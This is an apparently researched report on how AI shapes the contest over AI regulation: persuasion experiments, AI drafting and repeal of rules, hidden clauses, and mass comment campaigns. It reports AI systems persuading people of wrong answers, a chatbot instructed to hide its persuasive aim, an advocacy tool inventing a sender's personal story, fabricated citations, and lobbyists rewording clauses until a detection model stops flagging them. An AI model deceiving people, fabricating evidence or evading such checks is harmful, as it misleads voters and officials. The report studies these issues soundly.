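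The audience's knowledge matters, as well as whether both sides are argued. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked American students questions about physics, probability and logic, and had an AI argue with them for either the right answer or the wrong one. In the first conversation, on questions where the students were confident, the AI persuaded 84% of those it disagreed with when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. On the questions where students were least confident, the AI was no more persuasive when it was right.

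Jones and colleagues also tested whether people learn which adviser to trust. In one version of the experiment, students had four conversations with an AI, which then tried to talk them out of the correct answer they were most confident in. It succeeded with 48% of the students to whom it had given only bad advice and 38% of those to whom it had given only good advice, a gap that could be due to chance. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after every conversation, the AI that had given bad advice succeeded with 21% of students, and the one that had given good advice with 67%.

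Voters rarely get feedback of that kind about politics. If a chatbot tells them that a safety law will cost their state thousands of jobs, they may not learn for years whether it was right, and even then economists will disagree about what caused any job losses. A committee lawyer can check a model's quotation from a bill within minutes. This is another reason to expect truth to count for more in drafting and advocacy than in publicity, at least for claims about what a text says.

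Officials increasingly use AI to help them read, so it also matters how well AI models judge debates. In Carro and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading the debates, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although that fall could be chance. Both models are older than the best ones now available. In panels of copies of one model, judges in a correct minority changed their view more often than judges in a mistaken minority. Panels that mixed different models did better.

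Groups of people judged debates most accurately when they did not have to agree. Carro and colleagues combined individual human verdicts by a vote that gave confident judges more weight, and accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. Letting people discuss a debate after reading it did not improve accuracy.

### From paid conversations to campaigns

The people in these experiments had agreed to take part and were paid. A voter can delete a message from an unknown campaign, so a real campaign first has to get people to talk.

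Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to allow for this. Using an earlier generation of models, they found AI conversations about as persuasive as real campaign videos and adverts. Including the cost of reaching people, they estimated that AI would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. But they judged that ordinary methods would be much easier to expand, because campaigns can buy more airtime but would struggle to find many more people who want to talk to a chatbot.

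Models have become more persuasive since then. In an experiment from August 2025, Chen and colleagues found that AI conversations raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower in-state rate of college tuition by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. Greater persuasiveness should make each conversation better value, but it doesn't lead more people to start one.

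The effect of a campaign depends heavily on its reach. If a campaign gets 2% of a state's voters into a conversation that raises their support for a bill by 13 points on a 100-point scale, average support across the state rises by about a quarter of a point. A television advert with a tenth of the effect on each viewer would raise average support more if it reached a quarter of the state's voters.

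The effects also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 40% of the effect remained after one month, and Chen, Kalla and colleagues found in their first experiment that somewhat more than half remained after five weeks. In a September 2026 follow-up to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2,782 people rated the same stances again five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

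The researchers did not preregister this follow-up, and about three in ten people did not return for it, though the AI's lead remained after checks for bias from this dropout. It is also unclear whether repeated conversations would make the effect last. If they would, a side whose chatbot people chose to use every week would have a much bigger advantage than these figures suggest. Otherwise, AI persuasion would matter mostly in the weeks before a vote, when campaigns already spend most of their money.

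#### What happens when people know

Disclosure rules could reduce these effects, depending on what they make campaigns disclose. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required that people be told when they are talking to an AI system. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this kind of disclosure on 1,500 British adults who talked to a persuasive chatbot about one of 60 policy issues. The chatbot raised support by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent one. The label added almost no information, since at least 98% of participants in every group knew they had been talking to a chatbot.

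A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the stance it would argue for and the order to hide that it was trying to persuade. This cut the chatbot's effect to 6.3 points. The group also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties against it.

A law requiring that kind of disclosure from everyone would roughly halve the effect of both sides' chatbots. Under Tullock's formula, halving both sides' effort leaves their odds unchanged, so the rule would hurt only the side that relied more on chatbots. The experiment did not separate true arguments from false ones, so it gives no evidence that the rule would favour the side with the truer case.

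Using AI at all may damage a campaign's reputation. In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons read descriptions of a campaign that wanted to talk to them about an issue they cared about. When the campaign planned to use an AI chatbot instead of a person, people rated the outreach more than half a point less acceptable on a seven-point scale, and their opinion of the organisation behind it fell by about as much. They were no less willing to take part, however, so using AI may harm a campaign's reputation more than it reduces its audience.

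This penalty might not fall equally on the two sides of the AI dispute. People who saw AI as risky judged the organisation behind the chatbot more harshly than others did, and the experiment described only campaigns that disagreed with the reader. A campaign on AI rules that disagrees with someone who fears AI will usually favour lighter rules, so the lighter-rules side may have more to lose from using chatbots to persuade worried voters. A group that warns about AI might also look hypocritical to its supporters if it used a chatbot to recruit them, but the experiment did not test how people react to a campaign they agree with.

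Other research points the opposite way. Stanford's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* reports that Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and a colleague gave people arguments against their own views, and that people were more open to those arguments when they believed an AI had written them. They thought an AI would be better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. The findings are probably compatible, because people may assume that an AI is neutral until they learn that a campaign has told it what to argue. That would help campaigns that hid their purpose, whichever side they were on.

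Over time, people might become suspicious of good arguments too. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* argues that if AI becomes extremely persuasive without becoming reliably truthful, people will have less reason to trust any belief they reached through argument. Philosophers call this an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to doubt that one's grounds support a belief, rather than evidence that the belief is false. Someone who supports incident reporting because a chatbot explained it well has reason to doubt those grounds once she realises that the chatbot could have argued against it just as persuasively. She may still be right, but the fact that she was convinced is no longer much evidence that she is.

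### Whose case is truer?

Every experiment that found an advantage for truth used questions whose correct answers the researchers already knew, such as whether a COVID-19 claim was accurate or which answer to a physics question was right. Only some of the questions in the dispute over AI rules have known answers.

Claims about what a law says can be true or false. Both sides make false statements about bills, and if AI makes these easier to expose, the side that makes more of them will lose ground. An advantage for true claims would weaken the complaint about a patchwork of state laws where lobbyists apply it to safety laws for the largest developers. It would strengthen the complaint in Matt Schruers's example, where age checks clash with limits on personal information.

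Predictions are harder to judge, and both sides can cite the same evidence for theirs. After Claude Mythos Preview found software flaws, supporters of stricter rules could say that governments should oversee a model so good at finding them. Supporters of lighter rules could reply that Anthropic restricted the release without any law forcing it to. Both statements are accurate, but the two sides draw different conclusions because they disagree about whether the next company will be as careful.

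Refuting lies does not help resolve disagreements that are not about facts. Two people could accept the same estimate of the chance of a catastrophe and still disagree about how much economic growth to give up to reduce that chance, or about whether states or Congress should decide.

On questions without an agreed answer, AI may favour the side whose views the model happens to share, whether or not those views are true. In a 2025 paper, Carro and colleagues recorded which answers four AI models preferred on moral and other contested questions, then had the models debate them. One collection they drew on includes the question of whether artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work) is a threat to humanity. An AI judge found the models more persuasive when they defended their preferred answers, although another AI rated the arguments against those answers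 as better in quality. These results may not hold for human listeners.

Within a year or two of the RAISE Act's duties taking effect, people will be able to compare each side's predictions about costs, paperwork and companies leaving New York with what happened. Feedback of this kind taught Jones and colleagues' students to stop trusting an unreliable adviser. It will provide much less evidence about the risk of a catastrophe, because most people on both sides would predict a year without one anyway.

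## Who gains when AI drafts bills, amendments and regulations

In November 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, revealed that ChatGPT had written a law his council had adopted. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) recounts that he typed a 49-word prompt and received a full draft, with justifications, within seconds. Earlier that year Barry Finegold, a state senator in Massachusetts, had used ChatGPT to help write a bill regulating AI models, including ChatGPT. The legislature hadn't voted on the bill when the paper appeared.

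Finegold wanted stricter rules and got help with his draft almost for free, but he still needed colleagues to bring it to a vote. AI drafting therefore helps either side more when writing is a larger part of the work of changing a rule.

### Five steps from idea to clause

Suppose a campaign group wants New York to fine smaller AI developers that fail to report a critical safety incident, because the RAISE Act's fines apply only to large ones. Someone has to find every passage the change affects, write the new wording, check it against existing law, justify it, and answer objections.

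AI probably speeds up finding the relevant passages more than any other step. A model can read the act and the surrounding state law in minutes and list each place where company size matters. A lawyer can quickly check the listed passages but will find it harder to notice a missing one.

The writing is also fast, but the group must first decide what it wants, such as whether a company with $5 million in revenue should pay the same fine as one with $400 million. If nobody supplies a number, the model will fill one in, and a group in a hurry could ask legislators for a fine that nobody on its staff has thought about.

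Checking the clause takes longer than drafting it. A model can look for conflicts with other statutes and for cases in which courts rejected similar penalties. But it can invent cases, so a lawyer still has to look up each one. Some questions can't be answered from legal sources, such as whether the state has enough investigators to pursue small companies.

To justify the clause, the group needs evidence about how many companies it would affect, what reporting costs them and how often they have incidents. A model can gather the published evidence, but if nobody has counted the companies, somebody has to do that.

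A model can list the likely objections to a proposal and draft replies before opponents have spoken. But the most important objection may never be written down. If the committee chair is worried about one start-up in her district, the group will probably learn this by talking to her staff.

AI does most of the early work on a clause but much less of the late work, which often decides whether the clause survives. Groups without a lawyer gain the most from AI's help with the early steps. This helps the side that wants stricter rules, which has a backlog of policy ideas that nobody has written up, but it helps any small trade association just as much.

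### Trials of AI help with official writing

Researchers have tested AI on office writing far more than on legislation. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports the trial closest to policy work, which took place at the Central Bank of Ireland, a financial regulator. One group did two tasks with generative AI, and a control group did them without it. On the document-based task, the AI group's work scored 17% higher for quality and its completion time improved by 34%. On the data-based task, its work scored 12% lower for quality and it was no faster.

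Writing a regulation takes both kinds of work, because officials must summarise the documents and estimate the costs. Current models handle data much better than the old ones in that trial, so the loss on the data task may well have disappeared, and the gain on documents has probably grown.

The UK government reported a smaller gain from a trial of everyday use. Civil servants who used tools such as Microsoft 365 Copilot to draft documents, summarise emails and update records saved an average of 26 minutes a day, about 6% of a working day. The two results are compatible because civil servants spend only part of the day on tasks that AI can speed up.

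*AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, concludes that AI reliably speeds up professional, legal and academic writing in laboratory trials, but doesn't always improve its quality. Weaker writers often catch up with stronger ones in these trials, but the review suggests that much of this levelling in simple tasks may come from "passive pasting", when people hand in the AI's text with little or no change. If two lobbying groups both did this, their drafts would be about equally good, even if one group had better lawyers. That group would regain its advantage once somebody had to defend the draft in front of a committee.

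Lucău and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, tested the justification step by comparing six commercial models' reasoning for 15 Romanian Senate bills with the official memoranda explaining each bill. This task is more realistic than most laboratory writing tasks. But matching the official reasons shows only that a model can anticipate a government's arguments, which may be poor, and 15 bills are too few to separate the models precisely.

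These trials give some idea of how much faster the work goes, but almost no evidence of whether the faster side wins, because they didn't measure whether a clause survived a committee or a court.

### Nay's lobbying experiment

*Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (Nay, January 2023), one of the earliest tests of AI lobbying, covered two of the five steps, finding relevant law and writing to lawmakers. It gave an OpenAI model the title, subjects and summary of a bill in Congress, along with a company's description of its business from its annual filing. The model had to decide whether the bill might affect the company, explain why and rate its confidence. If it decided the bill might, it drafted a letter asking the bill's sponsor for changes.

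Nay tested whether text-davinci-003 could tell if a bill mattered to a company, using 485 pairs of bills and companies with known answers. The model was right 75.1% of the time. Most bills don't matter to most companies, so always answering "no" would have been right 70.9% of the time, or on only about 20 fewer pairs. But the previous version of the model was right only 52.2% of the time, and Nay expected the improvement to continue.

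The sample letter was fluent but probably useless. The model wrote it for the drug company Alkermes about a bill to make Medicare negotiate drug prices, which most drug companies would have wanted to weaken or kill. The letter expressed strong support for the negotiations, and for licensing competitors if they failed, then asked for more incentives for drug companies to negotiate.

The experiment now matters mainly as history, since current models would rarely mistake a client's interests so badly. Nay guessed that cheaper lobbying might help non-profits and individual citizens more than well-funded organisations, and that question is still open. But he also thought campaign donations arguably have more influence than anything a model can write.

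### Hiding a clause and finding it

Better drafting tools also make it easier to write microlegislation, the hard-to-spot clauses that worried Sanders and Schneier most. Their essay *How AI Could Write Our Laws*, on Schneier on Security, gives an example from 2013. Microsoft's lobbyists were behind a Massachusetts bill that restricted the commercial use of data about schoolchildren. Student privacy advocates liked the bill, but Microsoft wanted it to keep Google Docs out of classrooms.

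Changing a few words can weaken a bill. Suppose a state bill requires developers to report a critical safety incident "within 72 hours of learning of it", and a lobbyist persuades a committee to change this to "within 72 hours of confirming it". The bill's supporters can still announce a 72-hour deadline, but a developer can now investigate for 90 days before confirming the incident and report it on day 93 without breaking the law.

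Supporters of stricter rules could do the same. If a bill defines a developer as a company that trains a large model, adding "or modifies" after "trains" could require thousands of small firms that adapt other companies' models to file safety reports.

Sanders and Schneier imagined an automated system that would generate huge numbers of such clauses. It would predict whether a human reader would notice what each clause did and estimate how much money the clause would be worth to the client.

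Hidden clauses probably help individual companies more than either side of the dispute over AI rules. A company may know which word will cost it $10 million, whereas a campaign for public safety usually wants credit for its proposals, so it has less reason to hide them. Companies mostly want exemptions, which would make the rules lighter. But as the Microsoft case shows, a company may also want a strict rule that hurts its competitors. For example, a large AI developer could quietly support an audit requirement that it can afford and its smaller rivals can't.

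The same tools can expose these clauses. Sanders and Schneier drew on a study by the political scientist Amy McKay, who examined the 564 amendments to President Obama's health reform that the Senate Finance Committee considered in 2009. She compared them with the positions and donations of 866 lobbying groups. In some cases, lobbyists' comments had turned directly into amendments, and amendments were more likely to pass when the groups behind them had given money to particular senators on the committee.

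A watchdog reading 564 amendments at half an hour each would need 282 hours, or about seven working weeks. If ten of them contained a hidden favour, and a model flagged nine of those ten along with a tenth of the others, the watchdog would have 64 amendments to read, which would take 32 hours. Most of the flagged amendments would contain no favour, but one person could finish the job in a week. These error rates are invented, and real ones would depend on how well the lobbyists had disguised their work.

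Lobbyists can also run the check before they submit a clause, and keep rewording it until the model stops flagging it. A watchdog could respond by using several models, or by asking who would profit from each change and checking that against donations and lobbying records. That takes time, and a committee can adopt an amendment within hours. A small group that has no time to read the text gains very little from a tool that reads quickly. Sanders and Schneier therefore recommended narrower bills, more time between an amendment and the vote, and prompt disclosure of what lobbyists have asked for.

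### The Transportation Department's plan

Officials write far more binding text than lobbyists do, and under President Trump some have tried to hand much of that writing to AI. ProPublica reported that more than 100 US Department of Transportation employees attended a demonstration of rule-writing with Google's Gemini in December 2025. The presenter reportedly estimated that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work and called most of the explanatory text in the department's rules "word salad".

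At a later meeting, Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, said that getting a draft rule out of Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. He wanted rules to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days. According to the meeting notes, he said the department did not need a perfect rule or even a very good one, only one that was "good enough."

The staff who objected pointed out that the department's rules keep aircraft in the air and stop gas pipelines from exploding. Writing them takes knowledge of the subject, the statutes and the court decisions, and a mistake could lead to a lawsuit or a death. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules. One employee recalled that the document Gemini produced at the demonstration looked like a proposed rule but lacked the text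 that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, which is the second of the five steps.

The plan may have been partly for show. One administration technology official told ProPublica that it was "very much a marketing thing". But a staff member said the department had already used AI to draft a then-unpublished aviation rule. The best-documented use since then is more modest. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* describes the department using AI agents to sort public comments and detect whether they are favourable.

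### SweetREX

The other plan was to remove rules. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led, estimated in July 2025 that half of all federal regulations could be eliminated. For this work it used SweetREX, an AI tool named after its main developer, Christopher Sweet, who had recently been a third-year student at the University of Chicago. Wired's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX* reported that the tool ran mainly on Gemini and that staff from the Environmental Protection Agency, the State Department and other agencies joined a call about it in August 2025.

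DOGE developed the SweetREX software at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), a set of slides and instructions released under freedom of information law, shows how it was meant to work. For each section of a regulation, the software looked up the relevant statutes, judged whether the law required the section and recommended keeping it, deleting it or deleting part of it. Officials recorded their decisions in a spreadsheet. The software then drafted a proposed rule, grouped public comments by argument and drafted the final rule. Lawyers edited the drafts.

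DOGE's slides estimated that a section takes an average of 30 hours of work without AI, split equally between drafting, handling comments and writing the final rule, and 1.2 hours with it. The slides listed this as a 93% saving, but the figures work out at 96%. A gain as large as the one in the Irish trial would have cut the 30 hours to about 20. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* (May 2026) reported that a former Labor Department employee thought the estimates for handling comments without AI were "wildly incorrect", because that work often took weeks even on rules the department was rushing out.

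A HUD employee who took part in the review said the tool had made several errors, according to a Washington Post article that appears in The Jackpot as *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations*. FedScoop found that HUD did not list the tool in its inventory of AI uses, and a person familiar with the documents could not tell whether the department had changed any rules because of it. DOGE has since disbanded. Ascher and Lewis noted in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that the mass repeals DOGE promised for the autumn of 2025 did not arrive on schedule.

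But the idea has spread beyond DOGE. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) mentions a Treasury Department tool that can find regulations to rescind and draft the documents. Democracy Forward's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions* describes records confirming that the Department of Veterans Affairs used AI to repeal guidance documents. Democracy Forward is a legal group that opposes the administration, but the records are the department's own.

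### Removing rules and making them

SweetREX was much better suited to removing rules than to writing them, largely because of its instructions. Reviewers had to treat each proposed deletion as "the default case". Officials were asked for three or four sentences of reasons to keep a section the software had marked for deletion, but only about one to delete a section it would have kept. Substantial rewriting was "a last resort", and staff had to do it by hand in the draft documents.

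Similarly, of the nine criteria for finding fault with a rule, three concerned costs to private parties, barriers to innovation and burdens on business. Only one mentioned a rule's public benefits, and none covered rules that were too weak.

An agency that wanted more rules could write the opposite instructions. It could tell a model to look for dangers that the existing rules miss, treat filling each gap as the default and ask officials for four sentences of reasons before they left a gap open. Instructions this explicit would probably matter more than any leanings the model has by default.

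Even if the instructions were reversed, creating a rule would still be harder than deleting one. To delete a 72-hour reporting deadline, an official has to make one decision and explain it. To create one, she has to choose among 24 hours, 72 hours and 15 days, define an incident, decide which companies the rule covers and estimate what it will cost them. AI can draft all the options, but each choice needs evidence and somebody to take responsibility for it.

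American courts reduce this difference, because agencies must give reasons for repealing a rule as well as for making one. The Administrative Procedure Act lets judges set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court's leading decision on this standard, *State Farm* (1983), went against an administration that had repealed a car safety requirement. Ascher and Lewis argue that language models are prone to the errors the court listed there, such as ignoring an important part of the problem or offering an explanation that contradicts the evidence. They add that an agency would have to explain how it chose and instructed its model and why it trusts the results. That may be hard for an agency that bought a commercial model and cannot make the supplier reveal its training methods.

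Two recent rulings on funding decisions show how this can go wrong. In one, DOGE staff had fed descriptions of grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities into ChatGPT, asked whether each one related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and used the answers to cancel more than 1,400 grants. A federal court found the cancellations unconstitutional in May 2026. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) explains that the government argued ChatGPT's answers had not tainted its decisions, but the court treated those answers as the government's own. The written prompts also made the case easier to prove, since officials rarely leave such a plain record of their motives.

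The New Republic's *Judge Tells RFK Jr. to Stop Using Fake AI Studies* describes the other case, in which a judge paused a health department policy of funding only abstinence-based programmes to prevent teenage pregnancy. The department had cited studies that appeared not to exist or not to support its claims. The judge called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations".

New rules also fail in court. In February 2026 a federal court threw out a Federal Trade Commission rule on merger filings because the commission had not backed up its claims that the rule would catch illegal mergers and save staff time. A model can write a persuasive paragraph about benefits in seconds, but better writing would not have supplied the evidence the commission lacked.

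Companies also gain less from hasty repeals than they appear to. Nicholas Bagley, an administrative law expert at the University of Michigan, told the Washington Post that companies tend to be uncomfortable ignoring a rule that an agency has repealed illegally. A company that stops complying could be in trouble if a court restores the rule a year later. *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright*, from the pro-deregulation Americans for Prosperity Foundation, predicted swift legal challenges and stressed that DOGE's own slides left the decisions to agency staff.

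#### Regulators who are short of staff

Faster drafting looks especially attractive to regulators who have lost experts. The Transportation Department has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers. If AI cut the legal work on a section of a rule from 30 hours to 10 hours of checking, each lawyer could handle three times as many sections, and an office that had lost two thirds of its lawyers could produce as much as before.

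AI drafting helps a regulator only if its remaining lawyers can check the drafts. Speakers at an event covered by Newhouse (2025) said that agencies need skilled staff to get the full benefit of AI, and that those people were leaving the government in large numbers. Ascher thinks models could be well suited to reviewing research, setting out competing views and finding weaknesses in a draft, as long as accountable officials can meaningfully check the work. A regulator that still has its experts would therefore gain more from AI than one that has lost them. A careless regulator could publish more rules and lose more of them in court.

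#### What this means for AI rules

Few federal regulations apply specifically to AI developers, so a tool like SweetREX has little to delete. The side that favors lighter rules most wants to remove state laws, which a federal agency cannot repeal by editing its own regulations. Removing them usually takes an act of Congress, and quick drafting does little to get one passed.

Supporters of stricter AI rules have more use than opponents for an agency that can write new rules quickly. If Congress ordered an agency to set standards for auditing AI models by a deadline, a small office could use AI to compare the laws of New York, California and Illinois, draft several versions, and test each for loopholes before publishing one. But the office would answer to the president, and an administration that disliked the law could use AI to write a weak standard in 20 minutes and still meet the deadline.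 Critics of the standard might then need years in court to get it replaced.

Both sides can buy similar drafting tools outside government, but the people in office choose the tools government uses and write their instructions, so AI drafting there strengthens whichever side they favour. Agencies are likely to keep using language models after this administration ends, as *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* argues. A later president who wanted strict AI rules could therefore inherit the software and rewrite its prompts in a day, but might need years to rehire the engineers and lawyers who can judge its drafts.

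## Who gains when AI multiplies public comments and letters

Before an American agency adopts or repeals a rule, it usually has to publish the proposal and let people comment on it. Legislators have no such procedure, but they get letters. Comments and letters used to take some time and effort to write, and officials relied on that effort, perhaps more than they realised.

### What officials use comments for

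Some comments give regulators useful evidence. Mary Nichols, who ran the California Air Resources Board for 17 years, wrote in a Los Angeles Times opinion piece that people and business groups often told her agency about the burden of a proposed rule, and that it tried to tailor the rule in response. Similarly, a start-up can explain what having to report incidents within 72 hours would mean for a staff of twelve, which a regulator could not have looked up.

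Software can now invent personal details in letters to officials. In August 2026, a documentary researcher tried the website of a group that wanted California's attorney general to settle his lawsuit against Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery. She typed 14 words thanking him for working to block the merger. According to her account in The Contrarian, the site's AI then drafted a letter in her name that urged him to drop his opposition and described a painful search for work, which she had never mentioned. The group's co-founder says the software helps people tell their real stories, and the site lets senders review a draft. But an official who received that letter would have believed the story was hers.

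Officials also use comments to gauge public opinion. If a letter takes an hour to write, 200 letters show that 200 people cared enough to give up an hour. Letters that take ten seconds to write with AI don't show that effort. Comments were never an accurate gauge of opinion, even before AI. *What the data center votes mean for public engagement* (Sanchez, 2026) cites a study of 115 California cities which found that people who speak at public hearings are older, whiter, more often male and more likely to own homes than their neighbours.

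California law also requires agencies to accept written statements from interested people when they make rules, and to consider timely comments on environmental reviews, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) explains. Federal agencies must answer the significant points that commenters raise. An official who spends three minutes on each of 20,000 letters needs 1,000 hours, about half a working year. Staff have long avoided this work by grouping identical form letters. The advocacy software company CiviClick advertises an AI message generator with "auto-randomizing" text, according to Wilkins, in *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative*. Twenty thousand differently worded letters are harder to group, though an agency with a language model could still group them by argument.

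### Twenty thousand emails about water heaters

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against two rules on gas furnaces and water heaters. The rules would have charged manufacturers a fee on each gas appliance they sold and required electric models to reach 90% of sales by 2036. The district's staff had worked on the rules for about two years and estimated that the rules would prevent some 2,500 premature deaths.

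More than 20,000 emails opposing proposed pollution rules reached Southern California's air board before its vote, while most items on its agenda draw only a handful of comments. The emails came through CiviClick, and public affairs consultant Matt Klink took credit for the campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments*. Klink is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company, which opposed the rules. He did not answer questions about who paid. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the campaign had contacted more than half a million people in the region, so roughly one in 25 of them would have had to send a message to produce 20,000 emails.

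The district's staff contacted 172 people named on the emails, and only five replied, Takemura reported in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*. Two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three knew nothing about it. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of disowned messages overall could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The sample probably wasn't random, since someone who has just discovered a forgery has more reason to reply. Some of the emails also looked suspicious. One thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written, and several under different names came from the same CiviClick address. Clevinger suggested that people had forgotten what they sent.

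He also said that AI did not write the letters in this campaign, though CiviClick offers a tool for that and other clients use it. He would not explain how the messages were produced, citing confidentiality agreements. A Sierra Club campaigner who supported the rules strongly doubts his denial, but no public evidence contradicts it. The case politicians cite most often as a flood of AI comments may therefore include none written by AI. It still shows that 20,000 emails can affect a small board.

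The effect of the emails is also uncertain. Agency insiders told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision. Klink said in a sponsored article that the platform made "the ultimate difference", but he had services to sell. Patricia Lock-Dawson, the mayor of Riverside and a board member, said it was the wrong time for the rules because people were losing their jobs, according to KVCR News' *AQMD rejects rules to phase out gas heaters, appliances* (2025). She also said the gas company had been "just another voice". Two other board members, Janet Nguyen and Carlos Rodriguez, wrote in the Orange County Board of Supervisors' *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling* (2025) that more than 250 people had spoken against the phase-out. They said they had immediately known that their constituents opposed it, and had worked to "galvanize concern".

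The board faced plenty of other pressure to reject the rules. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed them. The night before the vote, the region's federal prosecutor threatened to sue if the board adopted them.

If a tie would also have defeated the rules, the emails decided the outcome only if they changed at least two of the seven votes against. Nguyen and Rodriguez had been campaigning for months, so the emails are unlikely to have changed their votes. There is no record of how the other members would have voted without the emails, and a member who already disliked the cost might have used them to justify a no vote. Nguyen and Rodriguez say it was the first time in over 25 years that the board had rejected a regulation its staff recommended. The vote was evidently unusual, but several unusual things happened at once, so its rarity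 doesn't show that the emails caused it.

### The Bay Area and North Carolina

A coalition backed by the Bay Area Council, a business group whose members include Chevron, sent the Bay Area's air regulators a much smaller batch of emails calling for studies of the economic impact of their rules. It used Speak4, a platform that advertises its use of AI. According to the Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026), a watchdog group obtained 85 of the emails, and the San Francisco Chronicle found at least ten people whose emails were sent without their consent. The Sierra Club supports the rules, and the coalition denies using AI.

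Eighty-five emails is a small number, and if the ten people are right, the offence was impersonation, which doesn't require AI. In November 2026 the Bay Area board delayed its ban on new gas water heaters by a year and exempted low-income owners and homes where the switch would be difficult. Officials expect the exemptions to cover about half of the region's water heaters, as Menconi reported in *Delayed gas water heater ban divides South Bay*. The board cited affordability. Opponents had wanted a full repeal, and nothing links the decision to the emails.

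In North Carolina, a similar campaign probably did its client some harm. *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline* (Soraghan, 2025) reports that in the summer of 2025 the seven commissioners of Forsyth County received between 1,000 and 1,500 emails supporting a gas pipeline expansion by the energy company Williams. Two commissioners, a Democrat and the board's Republican chair, replied to some of the senders, who had no idea what the commissioners were talking about. Williams insisted that local residents had chosen to take part, but its representative told the board that people had opted in on a "holistic basis" to supporting energy infrastructure, and he apologised.

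The commissioners then voted unanimously for a resolution raising safety and environmental concerns about the pipeline. Dan Besse, the Democrat, said the sloppy emails had not caused that result but had not helped. The Forsyth campaign was as crude as the one in Los Angeles, and both ran on CiviClick. Officials who answered a few of the emails learned within days that they could not trust the rest.

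### Who uses these tools, and who gets caught

In all three cases the emails served fossil fuel interests. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) reports that officials in several communities received seemingly fake feedback against renewable energy. These cases don't establish that only the side opposing regulation astroturfs with AI.

Groups that favour regulation use mass-letter tools too. Wendy Chou, of the environmental group Acterra, asked Bay Area residents to defend the gas-appliance rules with a tool that lets them edit a ready-made letter and send it to their board members. Food & Water Watch's *Don't Roll Back Public Comments* supplies a finished comment opposing a federal plan to drop public participation requirements for some air permits, including permits for AI data centers. Neither tool advertises AI. In both, the sender fills in a name and submits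 the text, as in the form-letter campaigns that offices have handled for decades.

The record of older fake comments is more mixed. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, and nearly 18 million were fake. The Contrarian blames the broadband industry, which did pay for millions of them. But New York's attorney general also found that one college student had submitted more than seven million fake comments in favour of keeping the rules.

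The recent pattern partly reflects who gets investigated. Environmental groups and a watchdog that monitors utilities did much of the work on the California cases, and they had no reason to check letters from their own allies. Journalists looked where the volume was unusual. The pattern may also reflect need, because an organisation with a million members can find 20,000 willing writers without forging names, while a trade association has to recruit them. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to take a random sample of letters from both sides of the same rule and phone each sender.

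None of these campaigns concerned AI rules. The closest comparison is the 25,000 petitions that three nonprofits gathered against the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, about as many as the messages CiviClick delivered in Los Angeles. Nobody has suggested that the petition signatures were false, but if an opponent did, a senator's office would have no quick way to check.

### Agentic flooding

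Many surges involve no campaign. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, define agentic flooding as an AI-caused surge in the number or complexity of requests to a government service that puts it under substantial strain. They had language models search 13 areas of government in each of 12 countries, from courts and benefits to public consultations. The models proposed 2,288 services where this might be happening. A service entered the dataset only if AI could plausibly make requests easier to make, there was evidence that requests had changed, and an official or a reputable outside source attributed the change to AI. After human review, 84 cases in 11 countries remained.

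In 90% of the cases requests became longer or more complex, and in 60% their number grew. Some filings in German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. In nearly all the cases, a language model wrote the text and a person submitted it by hand. Most senders were ordinary people acting in good faith, and only a few cases involved organised campaigns.

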